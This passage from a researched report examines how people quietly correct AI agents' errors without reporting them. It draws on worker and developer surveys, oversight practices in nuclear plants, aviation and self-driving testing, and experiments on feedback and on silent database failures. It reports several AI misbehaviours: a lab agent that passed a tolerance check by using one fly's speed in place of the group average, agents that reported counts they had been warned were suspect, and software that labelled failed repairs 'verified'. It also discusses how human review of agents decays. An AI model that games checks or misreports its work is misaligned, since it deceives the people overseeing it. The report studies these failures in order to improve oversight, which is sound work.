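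The result could still depend on details of the method. Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses of whether people changed code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, sooner than human-written code. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 analyses showed that they did, but only three did after allowing for lines in the same project changing together. A study of silent repairs would face the same problem, because one developer who fixes everything by hand could make most of the silent edits in a sample. An edit history also can't show what a developer told a colleague, or why someone who repeatedly fixed the same line never mentioned it.

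## Surveys and interviews: what people who supervise AI say they do

Researchers can use surveys to find out whether developers tell colleagues about the repairs they make, which edit histories can't show. Two surveys published in 2026 come closest to the subject. In one, thousands of office workers estimated how much time they spend making AI usable, and in the other, developers said when they step in to correct a coding agent. The published results of neither survey include how often people tell anyone about the mistakes they fix, which is the reporting rate r in the earlier arithmetic. Without that rate, nobody can say how much of this work is unreported repair.

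### What 6.4 hours a week consists of

The larger survey is the Work AI Index 2026, reported in *Botsitting, botshitting, and the hidden human labor of AI at work* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026). It covered 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer and who responded between December 2025 and January 2026. Half were in the United States and a quarter each in the United Kingdom and Australia. The workers reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", which covers everything from giving AI the background it needs to cleaning up after it.

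| Activity | Hours a week | Has something gone wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 | Not necessarily |
| Checking its output | 2.2 | Not necessarily |
| Debugging | 1.7 | Yes |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 | Sometimes |

If people sorted their time as these categories suggest, they spent at most about 1.9 hours a week on failures. Those hours don't measure unreported repair, because a clerk who spends 1.8 hours a week correcting currencies would give the same answer whether they told IT about every error or told nobody. Some of the 6.4 hours may also have gone into process fixes, since writing an agent a standing instruction is a way of giving it context.

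Hours are also a poor measure of how many repairs people make. A support lead who corrects 100 refunds a week at eight seconds each spends 13 minutes on them, and would probably not remember them when filling in a questionnaire. In the survey, 77 percent of workers said they had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, and 30 percent said they did so at least weekly. The average cleanup took about 20 minutes, which suggests that people were thinking of the larger repairs.

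The wording of the questions seems to have mattered too. Respondents said that 36 percent of their sessions with AI failed outright and needed a restart or substantial rework. Based on the report's percentages, they also spent about 17 hours a week with AI. At that rate, nearly everyone should have redone something every week, yet only 30 percent said they had. Perhaps respondents took "AI-assisted work" to mean finished documents, and didn't count an answer they had thrown away and asked for again.

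The most quoted figure is that 69 percent of AI users admit to "botshitting", which Hinds and colleagues define as passing on AI-generated work that one hasn't verified, doesn't fully understand or couldn't defend. But they also count using tools the employer hasn't approved (38 percent) and blaming AI for one's own mistakes (28 percent), so someone who checks every line but uses an unapproved tool would be among the 69 percent. The answers to a narrower question give a better idea of how often checking lapses, as 39 percent said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked. More troubling, 12 percent knowingly passed on output they believed was wrong, which means they noticed the failure and didn't repair it.

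A high rate of repair can be a good sign. Among people who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work, 79 percent had caught and fixed an AI error in the past month, compared with 64 percent of those Hinds and colleagues class as low achievers. The first group may have encountered more errors, but they may also have checked more carefully. Edmondson similarly found that better-led hospital units recorded more drug errors.

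### Why workers might keep AI's mistakes to themselves

People told Hinds and colleagues that when AI gave them a poor result, they added context, tried again, switched tools or did the task themselves. Sixty percent sometimes ran the same prompt through several tools because the first answer wasn't good enough. This is first-order problem solving, because it leaves the first tool unchanged. The published responses don't include telling a colleague or the IT department.

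The nearest result is that two-thirds of workers said their organization had asked for feedback on its AI tools, although only 54 percent of customer support workers said so. Such a request could be an annual satisfaction form sent to everyone, so this doesn't show that anyone reported a particular error.

Other answers suggest reasons for silence that did not arise in the hospital studies. About a third of workers said they hide their use of AI, and it is hard to report a tool's mistakes without admitting to using it. The 38 percent who use unapproved tools would also be admitting that they used a tool without approval. Another 41 percent said their own preferences determine which tools they use. If a worker chose a tool herself, there may be no colleague who maintains it and can act on a report.

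Fear of losing one's job may make this worse. In organizations that had cited AI as a reason for layoffs, 64 percent of workers hid their AI use, compared with 18 percent in organizations without layoffs. The two groups probably differ in other ways, including how heavily they use AI, so the layoffs may not explain the whole gap. Still, a clerk who suspects that the agent will replace her has an obvious reason not to help IT improve it.

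### Who paid for the survey, and who answered it

The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports that Glean, which sells AI software to employers, sponsors the Work AI Institute that produced the index. Three of the ten authors work at the institute. The other seven are academics: Hancheng Cao of Emory University, Yong Suk Lee of Notre Dame, Paul Leonardi of UC Santa Barbara, Aruna Ranganathan of UC Berkeley, Jen Rhymer of University College London, Steven Rogelberg of UNC Charlotte and Bob Sutton of Stanford.

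There is no sign that the sponsor altered any numbers. It more likely influenced what the survey covered and how the report explains the results. In the headline of its press release, *Workers say AI saves 11 hours a week*, Glean goes on to blame a lack of context for offsetting the gains, and the report recommends platforms that supply AI with a company's context, which Glean sells. Giving AI context is also the largest item in the 6.4 hours, and without it the figure would be 4.1. A company that sold incident-reporting software might well have paid for a survey about reporting.

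The sample leans toward people who know AI well. About a third of the respondents (2,028 of 6,000) work in IT, and some of them are presumably the people others would report a fault to. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that technology workers and senior staff are overrepresented, but say their main findings hold after adjusting for role and industry.

Such adjustments can't correct faulty memories. Leonardi told the newspaper that "most people don't realize" how much time they spend working on the tools. If he is right, the 6.4 hours is an average of guesses and could be too low. It could also be too high if frustrating sessions are easier to remember than smooth ones.

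### How closely developers say they watch

The developers' survey asked more directly about supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The researchers recruited 124 through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Half used agents daily, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States. The researchers received 583 submissions but excluded 251 that people had finished implausibly fast, along with a smaller number of duplicates, incomplete answers and suspected bots.

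Of these developers, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They gave these reasons for intervening:

| Reason for stepping in | Developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
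| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The percentages are shares of developers, not of interventions, so they don't show which problem came up most often. Some of these problems have a lasting cause, such as an agent that regularly changes too much, while others come from one vague request and won't recur.

Many developers seem to have learned from stepping in. Among those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66 percent wanted agents to stop and ask when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40 percent of the others. They suggested this process fix to the researchers when asked, but Wu and colleagues do not report whether the developers had also suggested it to anyone who builds or configures the agents. Only 20 percent said they logged or audited what their agents did, so a colleague investigating a failure would usually have had few records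 to work from.

Some failures never happen because developers have stopped using agents for certain tasks. Thirty-eight percent of developers chose to work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. That is sensible for the developer, but it also lowers the count of failures, as in tianpan.co's example of staff who avoid certain requests.

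The 57 percent is hard to reconcile with what the 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said a year earlier. They rarely followed an agent's work as it happened, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. The survey question may explain part of the difference, since someone who reads the finished code and sends it back could fairly say that they watch the output and intervene when needed. The interviewees also tended to give their agents small, quick tasks, and 12 of them worked at the same company.

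The interviews are more relevant to reporting. Most of the developers corrected agents through prompts and made little use of lasting instructions, though one described a file of instructions for the agent as an asset "you're constantly maintaining". Another relied on agents that a different team had set up, and didn't think their own team could choose the model. Like the furniture maker's clerk, this developer depends on somebody else to change the agent.

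Dhanorkar and colleagues also heard a practical reason for repairing code by hand. When developers ask an agent to fix one thing, they feel they have to review all the code again in case the agent has changed something else. Editing a single line themselves avoids that review. But editing by hand isn't always easier. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent a long time finding their way around code they hadn't written.

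### Whether overseers have the time and authority to report

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that organizations treat agents' users as a safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job. They base this on interviews and on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test how well agents carry out ordinary research tasks.

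Their best evidence concerns how much effort it takes to find out what an agent did. In one study they cite, a team of five agents had to name the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take most people about half an hour to read. An overseer who knew the answer could correct a wrong city in seconds. She could also report the error without reading any of the messages, but explaining why it happened would take far longer than fixing it.

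In the laboratory, one agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speed of each fly and then of the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. An overseer who only corrected wrong answers would have found nothing to correct, even though the same shortcut could give a badly wrong result with a different fly.

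These scientists are unusual overseers, however, because their job was to look for agents' failures and discuss them with colleagues. That gave them the time and the audience that Passi and Singh say other users lack. The report recommends that employers set aside time for oversight, decide in advance what counts as an incident and how to report it, and name who can stop an agent, but it doesn't measure how many employers already do so. Passi also worked on the interviews with the 17 developers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

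In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent of developers agreed that reviewing code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People this short of time may not repair every failure they suspect, let alone report it.

### Amazon's account of how review decays

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued that having a person approve an agent's actions is a weaker safeguard than companies think. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes him as saying that reviewers will "do a good job," then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He attributes the decline to the normalization of deviance, Vaughan's term for how people at NASA came to accept damage as routine. His example is a nurse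 who responds to every alarm on her first day in an emergency room, grows used to false alarms, and eventually misses a real one.

Brandwine speaks as an experienced practitioner and gives no figures for how many approvals it takes before people become careless, or how many bad actions they then let through. He also describes Amazon as weighing the risk of untested software against the risk of falling behind, which gives the company a reason to want agents that don't wait for approval.

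It is plausible that people review agents' requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but Wu and colleagues list this among the hypotheses that still need testing. Of the developers they surveyed, 64 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 70 percent among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 percent among those who didn't, so knowing about the danger evidently wasn't enough to make people careful. But a survey taken at one time can't show a decline, and some of these approvals were probably reasonable because the action was familiar and harmless.

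Even if Brandwine is right, his account applies better to people who approve an agent's work than to people who repair it. The nurse stops responding to alarms because most of them are false, but the clerk finds 36 real errors a week, which gives her a reason to keep checking at least the currency field.

Amazon's alternative is to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, whether or not they approved each step. Its logs record the agent's actions as the agent's own, taken on that person's behalf. If the same logs included the person's own corrections, someone could compare the two and find repairs the person had never mentioned. But a person who will be blamed for an agent's mistake has more reason to fix it quietly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46 percent of developers already worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer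 felt was theirs.

### How to ask about unreported repair

Adding the question "Do you report the AI errors you fix?" to the next survey would reveal little about how many repairs go unreported. Most people know which answer sounds better, and even honest answers could mislead, because the survey would measure the share of people who report errors rather than the share of repairs they report. Suppose a clerk corrects 144 invoices in four weeks and mentions one of them to a colleague in IT. She can truthfully say that she reports errors, although she has reported fewer than 1 percent of those she fixed. If every overseer did the same, the survey would show that 100 percent of them report errors.

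Asking about the last mistake each person corrected would work better. Researchers could ask what the mistake was, how long it took to fix, whether the person had seen it before, whether they told anyone other than the agent, and, if so, whether whoever they told could change anything. People would have less to remember and would find it harder to pick an occasion when they behaved well. They would still leave out corrections so routine that they no longer think of them as corrections, so the researchers would need to check a sample of the answers against records of the work.

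## Practices that turn repairs into process fixes, and how well they work

After a survey counts unreported repairs, someone still has to act on them. Laws on AI incidents help little because most apply only after serious harm. Some older safety rules cover faults that people have worked around, and let the work continue as long as someone records the fault where others will see it.

### Nuclear plants: adding up the workarounds

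Operators of nuclear plants sometimes do by hand what faulty equipment should do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operator Workarounds* (2002), a procedure for its inspectors, defined an operator workaround as an action that compensates for a degraded condition and complicates plant operation. Inspectors had to check that plants entered these problems in their corrective action programs, where staff record faults and track the work on them. Twice a year, inspectors also reviewed the cumulative effect of the workarounds. One extra manual step may be harmless, but an operator with five may run out of time in an emergency.

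The procedure also warned that a plant may stop tracking a workaround while the fault remains. This can happen when the plant formally adopts the workaround as its long-term solution. The furniture maker would be doing this if it wrote "check the currency on Canadian invoices" into the clerk's job description and considered the matter closed.

In December 2016, the NRC dropped its requirement to inspect at least one workaround, according to the revision history in its *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026). Under that procedure, plants should still "expeditiously" resolve cases in which people stand in for automatic equipment. Workarounds are now one of many subjects that inspectors may choose to examine under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026). Workarounds should also be included in two trend reviews a year, which look for related problems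 that may point to a more serious one.

Under the current procedure, inspectors should consider whether a department that reports few problems has set its threshold for reporting too high. One suggested interview question is whether staff have informal ways of dealing with issues outside the official program, which is in effect a question about unreported repairs. Inspectors should also watch for people who don't report problems because a report would add to a heavy workload or because earlier reports led to nothing. Tucker and Singer suspected the latter reason in hospitals where managers asked about problems but didn't solve them.

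These documents describe what inspectors look for but contain no figures on whether plants had fewer workarounds as a result. They show that a regulator considered it practical to ask about the total number of workarounds as well as individual faults. Similarly, the furniture maker could ask its clerk how many of the agent's habits she now has to remember and whether her stand-in could manage them all.

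### Aircraft: repairs with a deadline

Airliners often fly with something broken. Each airline has a minimum equipment list, approved by its regulator, which sets out the items that may be out of order and the conditions for flying without them. Someone records the defect in the aircraft's log, a label in the cockpit marks the broken item, and the airline has a deadline for repairing it. The standard deadlines in the United States are 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on the item, though some items have their own. The next crew reads the log, the maintenance department tracks the deadline, and the regulator can inspect the records. If the deadline passes without a repair or an authorized extension, the aircraft may not fly.

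The furniture maker could treat the currency fault the same way. The clerk would keep correcting entries, but after ten days her colleague in IT would have to fix the agent or stop using it for Canadian invoices, so she would not need to argue for a fix.

Deadlines only work for defects that somebody logs, and nobody logged one of the early faults on the Lion Air aircraft. A deadline can also restart without a real repair if a mechanic tests the item, finds nothing wrong and closes the entry, and the defect is then logged again as a new one. Rules about repeated defects are meant to catch this, but they too depend on complete logs. Deadlines may also encourage hasty repairs, which can be worse than the defect.

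### Self-driving cars: counting every takeover

Until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to give the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) something close to a full count of overseers' interventions. Each year, the companies had to report how many miles the cars drove themselves, how often someone disengaged the system, and why. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a disengagement occurred when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over.

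The count depended on the driver's caution as well as the car's ability. Suppose two companies' cars each make ten dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 100 times. The other tells them to wait until they clearly need to, and they take over 20 times. The first company looks five times worse, although its drivers may well be safer. A company could also improve its figures by testing on easier roads.

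The DMV ended these reports in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies had called for the change, partly because reporting was a burden. They also had an obvious interest in publishing fewer unflattering numbers, but the objection is sound because a takeover is not necessarily a failure. The DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, which is broader than the definition in the Assembly's paper. If companies also differed over which deactivations to report, their totals were even harder to compare.

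Test drivers' takeovers now count only when they respond to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. Companies must also report hard braking during testing, and cases where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The DMV previously learned of these stops from social media and the news.

The new rule should remove many routine takeovers from the count, but it may also leave out mistakes by a system that is working as designed. If a car misjudges a cyclist's path without any malfunction and the driver intervenes, the company could argue it has no system failure to report. Similarly, the clerk's agent isn't malfunctioning when it reads a dollar sign as US dollars, so an employer that logged only software errors would miss the currency fault.

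### Nurses trained to look for causes

Recording a repair doesn't mean anyone will look for its cause. Bijl, Ahaus and colleagues (2019), in *Role of lean leadership in the lean maturity—second-order problem-solving relationship*, studied 14 nursing teams at a Dutch hospital that was training its wards in lean methods, which aim to remove waste by improving processes. The training taught nurses to discuss problems in groups, collect data, make changes and check the results.

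The researchers interviewed the leader and two nurses from each team. They scored how far each team had adopted lean methods, and used scenarios to place each person on an eight-level scale of problem solving. The top five levels counted as second-order problem solving, beginning with telling the person or department responsible. People in teams with more developed lean practices scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68, and those practices statistically accounted for 46 percent of the variation in problem solving.

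The relationship is strong, but the study measured only what people said they would do, and a nurse who has spent a year learning to look for root causes knows how to give a good answer. Both scores also came from the same interviews, and nobody checked whether the problems became rarer.

The evidence about leaders is weaker. Only one team scored high on both measures, and its leader encouraged nurses to investigate problems and carry out solutions themselves. In two other teams with well-developed lean practices, leaders kept more control and nurses scored lower on problem solving. But the high-scoring team was also the only one that had been in the program for more than two years, so its nurses may have had more practice. Leaders who hand over responsibility should also stay available, because Tucker's experiments on access to process owners suggest that people making difficult repairs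 need someone within reach.

### From a correction to a change

An employer using an AI agent has an advantage over these hospitals, because software can record the repairs as people make them. Suppose the furniture maker saves each of the agent's entries along with the version the clerk approves. In one week, the two versions differ in 60 of the 1,000 pairs. The clerk's colleague in IT can work through those 60 in five steps.

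1. *Capture the difference.* For each changed entry, the log holds the supplier, the field, the agent's value and the clerk's value.
2. *Group similar corrections.* In 36 of the 60, she changed US dollars to Canadian dollars. The other 24 are scattered, and some aren't repairs at all, such as a note she added for the auditor.
3. *Find the cause.* He compares the 36 invoices with Canadian invoices that the agent read correctly. The correct ones print "CAD" beside the total, while the others mention Canadian dollars only at the foot of the page.
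4. *Change something.* He could add an instruction to read the foot of the page, or give the agent a tool that looks up each supplier's usual currency. Before using either, he tests it on old invoices, including American ones that mention Canadian dollars in the small print.
5. *Check for recurrence.* He counts the same correction over the following weeks, along with the number of invoices from the suppliers concerned.

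The last step can mislead him in two ways. If the clerk stops checking currencies because she has heard about the fix, her corrections will fall to zero whether or not it worked, so somebody has to compare a random sample of unchanged entries with the originals. A rare fault may also not appear for a while by chance. If it normally occurs at random about once every two weeks, there is about a 14 percent chance that it won't appear for four weeks even if the fix did nothing, and a 5 percent chance that it won't appear for six. For a fault that normally causes 36 errors a week, waiting a few days is enough.

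The fourth step can also include changing the model's training, but usually only the company that develops the model can do this. The furniture maker can send its corrections to the developer, but can't tell when or whether they will have an effect.

Automatic capture removes most of the burden of reporting, since the clerk only has to make the correction, but it doesn't record her reasons. The firm could make her choose a reason from a menu each time, but in the hospitals Koppel and colleagues studied, most of the explanations staff gave for overriding the barcode system were only that the barcode wouldn't scan. Her colleague would do better to find the group of 36 first and then ask her about it once.

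A log of corrections also shows how fast the clerk works and, after an audit, how many errors she misses. If her manager uses it to rate her, she has a reason to make fewer visible corrections, and the log becomes less useful for improving the agent. In the Texas hospitals, nurses marked failures on unsigned cards, but leaving out names achieves little in a firm with one clerk. The firm could instead restrict the log to the colleague who maintains the agent and promise the clerk that it won't be used in her appraisal, though she would have to believe the promise for this to work.

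### What agents learn from edits and feedback

Some systems automate several of these steps. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that organizes seminars by email and learns from its user's corrections. If the user changes the date format in one draft, later drafts follow it. When a speaker makes a request that no existing rule covers, such as giving the talk by video, the agent stops and asks the user, and the answer becomes a rule for later cases.

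Ten people used the system on two consecutive days with simulated speakers. On seven-point scales, their rating of the effort involved fell from 3.20 to 1.88, and their reliance on the agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75. The fall in effort narrowly missed statistical significance. Everyone used the version that learns, so some of the fall may have come from practice. Two organizers then used the system to invite 27 real speakers to three events, approving each action themselves. One found it necessary to return to simulations because "real life is super complex".

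Learning from a single edit can produce a rule that is too broad. An agent that sees the clerk correct the sawmill's currency might conclude that all Canadian suppliers bill in Canadian dollars, and start making errors on those that bill in US dollars. Participants' growing comfort with the agent is also a risk. One planned to spend less time reading the speakers' individual replies and rely on the summary display. That may be sensible, but it could also be the start of automation complacency caused by successful process fixes.

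A common objection to learning from corrections is that they are noisy. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that only 47.9 percent of the critical feedback in a sample of real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference, not reporting an error. A language model classified the feedback, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of the classifications checked.

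The researchers then asked two models to improve flawed answers, with and without the feedback. Some answers contained errors the researchers had planted, and others came from real conversations.

| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
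| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case. The results for planted errors are more reliable, because in real conversations the AI judge that decided whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human reviewers.

The study also suggests that AI may be unreliable at checking whether a fix has worked. The researchers took cases where only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a strong model which answer was better. In real conversations, it chose the corrected answer 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. A firm that relied on such a judge could throw away good fixes. For the currency fault, it would be much safer to test the fix on old invoices with known currencies.

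These figures measure whether feedback improves the answer it refers to, which is still first-order problem solving. The same is true of the results in *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where people edit a model's written reasoning directly instead of describing the mistake in chat. *Deep Interaction* reports an improvement of more than 25 percent in the success of corrections, with about 40 percent less text for the model to process. That makes repair easier, but the next person to ask the question may meet the same error. In the *TellOnce* tests, which did look at later tasks, a memory of past corrections helped only modestly.

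Learning from corrections also requires that someone look at the output. When there is too much to check, an employer has to choose. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, prove that the best policy under their assumptions is to send an output to a reviewer when

η > α + βc

where η is the probability that the reviewer would change it, c is the cost of reviewing it, and α and β depend on the budget and on how many needless reviews the employer will accept. With α at 2 percent and β at 1 percent per minute, an invoice that takes one minute to check needs more than a 3 percent chance of being wrong, and one that takes ten minutes needs more than 12 percent.

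In practice, the employer has to estimate η from past corrections. Nobody learns about errors in outputs that skip review, so a new kind of failure could go undetected. The employer should therefore also review a random sample of the skipped outputs.

### When written instructions are not enough

An instruction is usually the easiest thing to change, but agents don't reliably follow instructions. Broken constraints were the most common failure in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues analyzed. The evidence described earlier on standing instruction files for coding agents is more about how those files change than whether they improve the code.

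*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports a controlled test of instructions in another kind of work, in which agents answered questions by querying databases. If a query misnames a filter, the database may ignore the filter and return a plausible but wrong number without an error message. Of 15 public research databases tested, 11 failed silently in this or a similar way.

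Simple arithmetic can detect some of these failures. Suppose a catalog lists 120 human tissue samples, 30 of them from the liver. The number from the liver plus the number from elsewhere should be 120. If the database ignores the liver filter, it returns 120 for both, so the sum is 240 and the check fails. The researchers' system, SilentGuard, runs these checks automatically and withholds any count that fails.

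| What the agents had, when the database was faulty | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0% |
| An instruction to inspect every result | 72.3% |
| A warning when a count failed an automatic check | 70.1% |
| The warning, plus permission to say that the count was uncertain | 18.2% |
| SilentGuard, which withheld the count | 1.7% |

These are averages over seven models. The general instruction had almost no effect, and agents often reported a count after a warning that it was suspect. Permission to give no answer helped much more, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59 percent across models. Withholding the count worked for all seven but left most questions unanswered. The furniture maker could apply this by having the form reject any entry whose currency differs from the supplier's record until the clerk confirms it.

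Another experiment compares catching a failure with removing its cause. The researchers changed one filter name in the documentation for nine real databases, then gave that documentation to agents. Unprotected agents answered 3.5 percent of questions correctly, and agents with SilentGuard answered 69.5 percent correctly. With the right documentation, unprotected agents answered 92.1 percent correctly. The process fix did better than the safeguard, but the researchers had planted the fault and so didn't have to look for it.

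Instructions also pile up, as they did for the man who kept adding checks for out-of-date documents. After a year, nobody may remember which instructions still matter, and some may contradict each other. Each instruction could have a review date, similar to the aircraft deadline, along with the name of the person responsible for it and an example of the failure it should prevent. On that date, her colleague would run the example without the instruction. If a newer version of the agent reads the sawmill's invoice correctly, he can delete the instruction.

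### Automatic repair

Dip and colleagues tried letting software make the corrections as well. When a check failed, one version of their system counted again in a different way. It gave the right count 57.3 percent of the time on the kinds of fault they had designed it for. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 36 tasks with each, without a language model.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
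|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Withhold counts that fail the check | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Repair counts that fail the check | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Automatic repair returned almost twice as many correct counts as withholding, but also almost twice as many wrong ones. Both methods returned the same 53 wrong counts, on faults that the check couldn't detect. Automatic repair's other 49 wrong counts were failed repairs that the system had marked as verified.

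Repair and withholding were each correct on about 44 percent of the questions they answered, but repair answered 87 more, 38 correctly and 49 wrongly. Those extra answers are worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct answer is more than about 1.3 times the harm of a wrong one. That could be true for a rough search for promising data, but is unlikely to be for payments to suppliers. The balance would also change with the mix of faults, since repairs always succeeded on one kind and almost never on another.

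The "verified" label makes the failed repairs more dangerous, because the clerk has less reason to open the original invoice when a count is marked verified than when it is missing. Automatic repair can also hide a fault, as the clerk's silent corrections do. If the furniture maker allowed automatic repair, the software should keep the original value, record each change, and count the changes by supplier and field. Someone should also compare a sample of the repaired entries with the invoices before trusting the rest.
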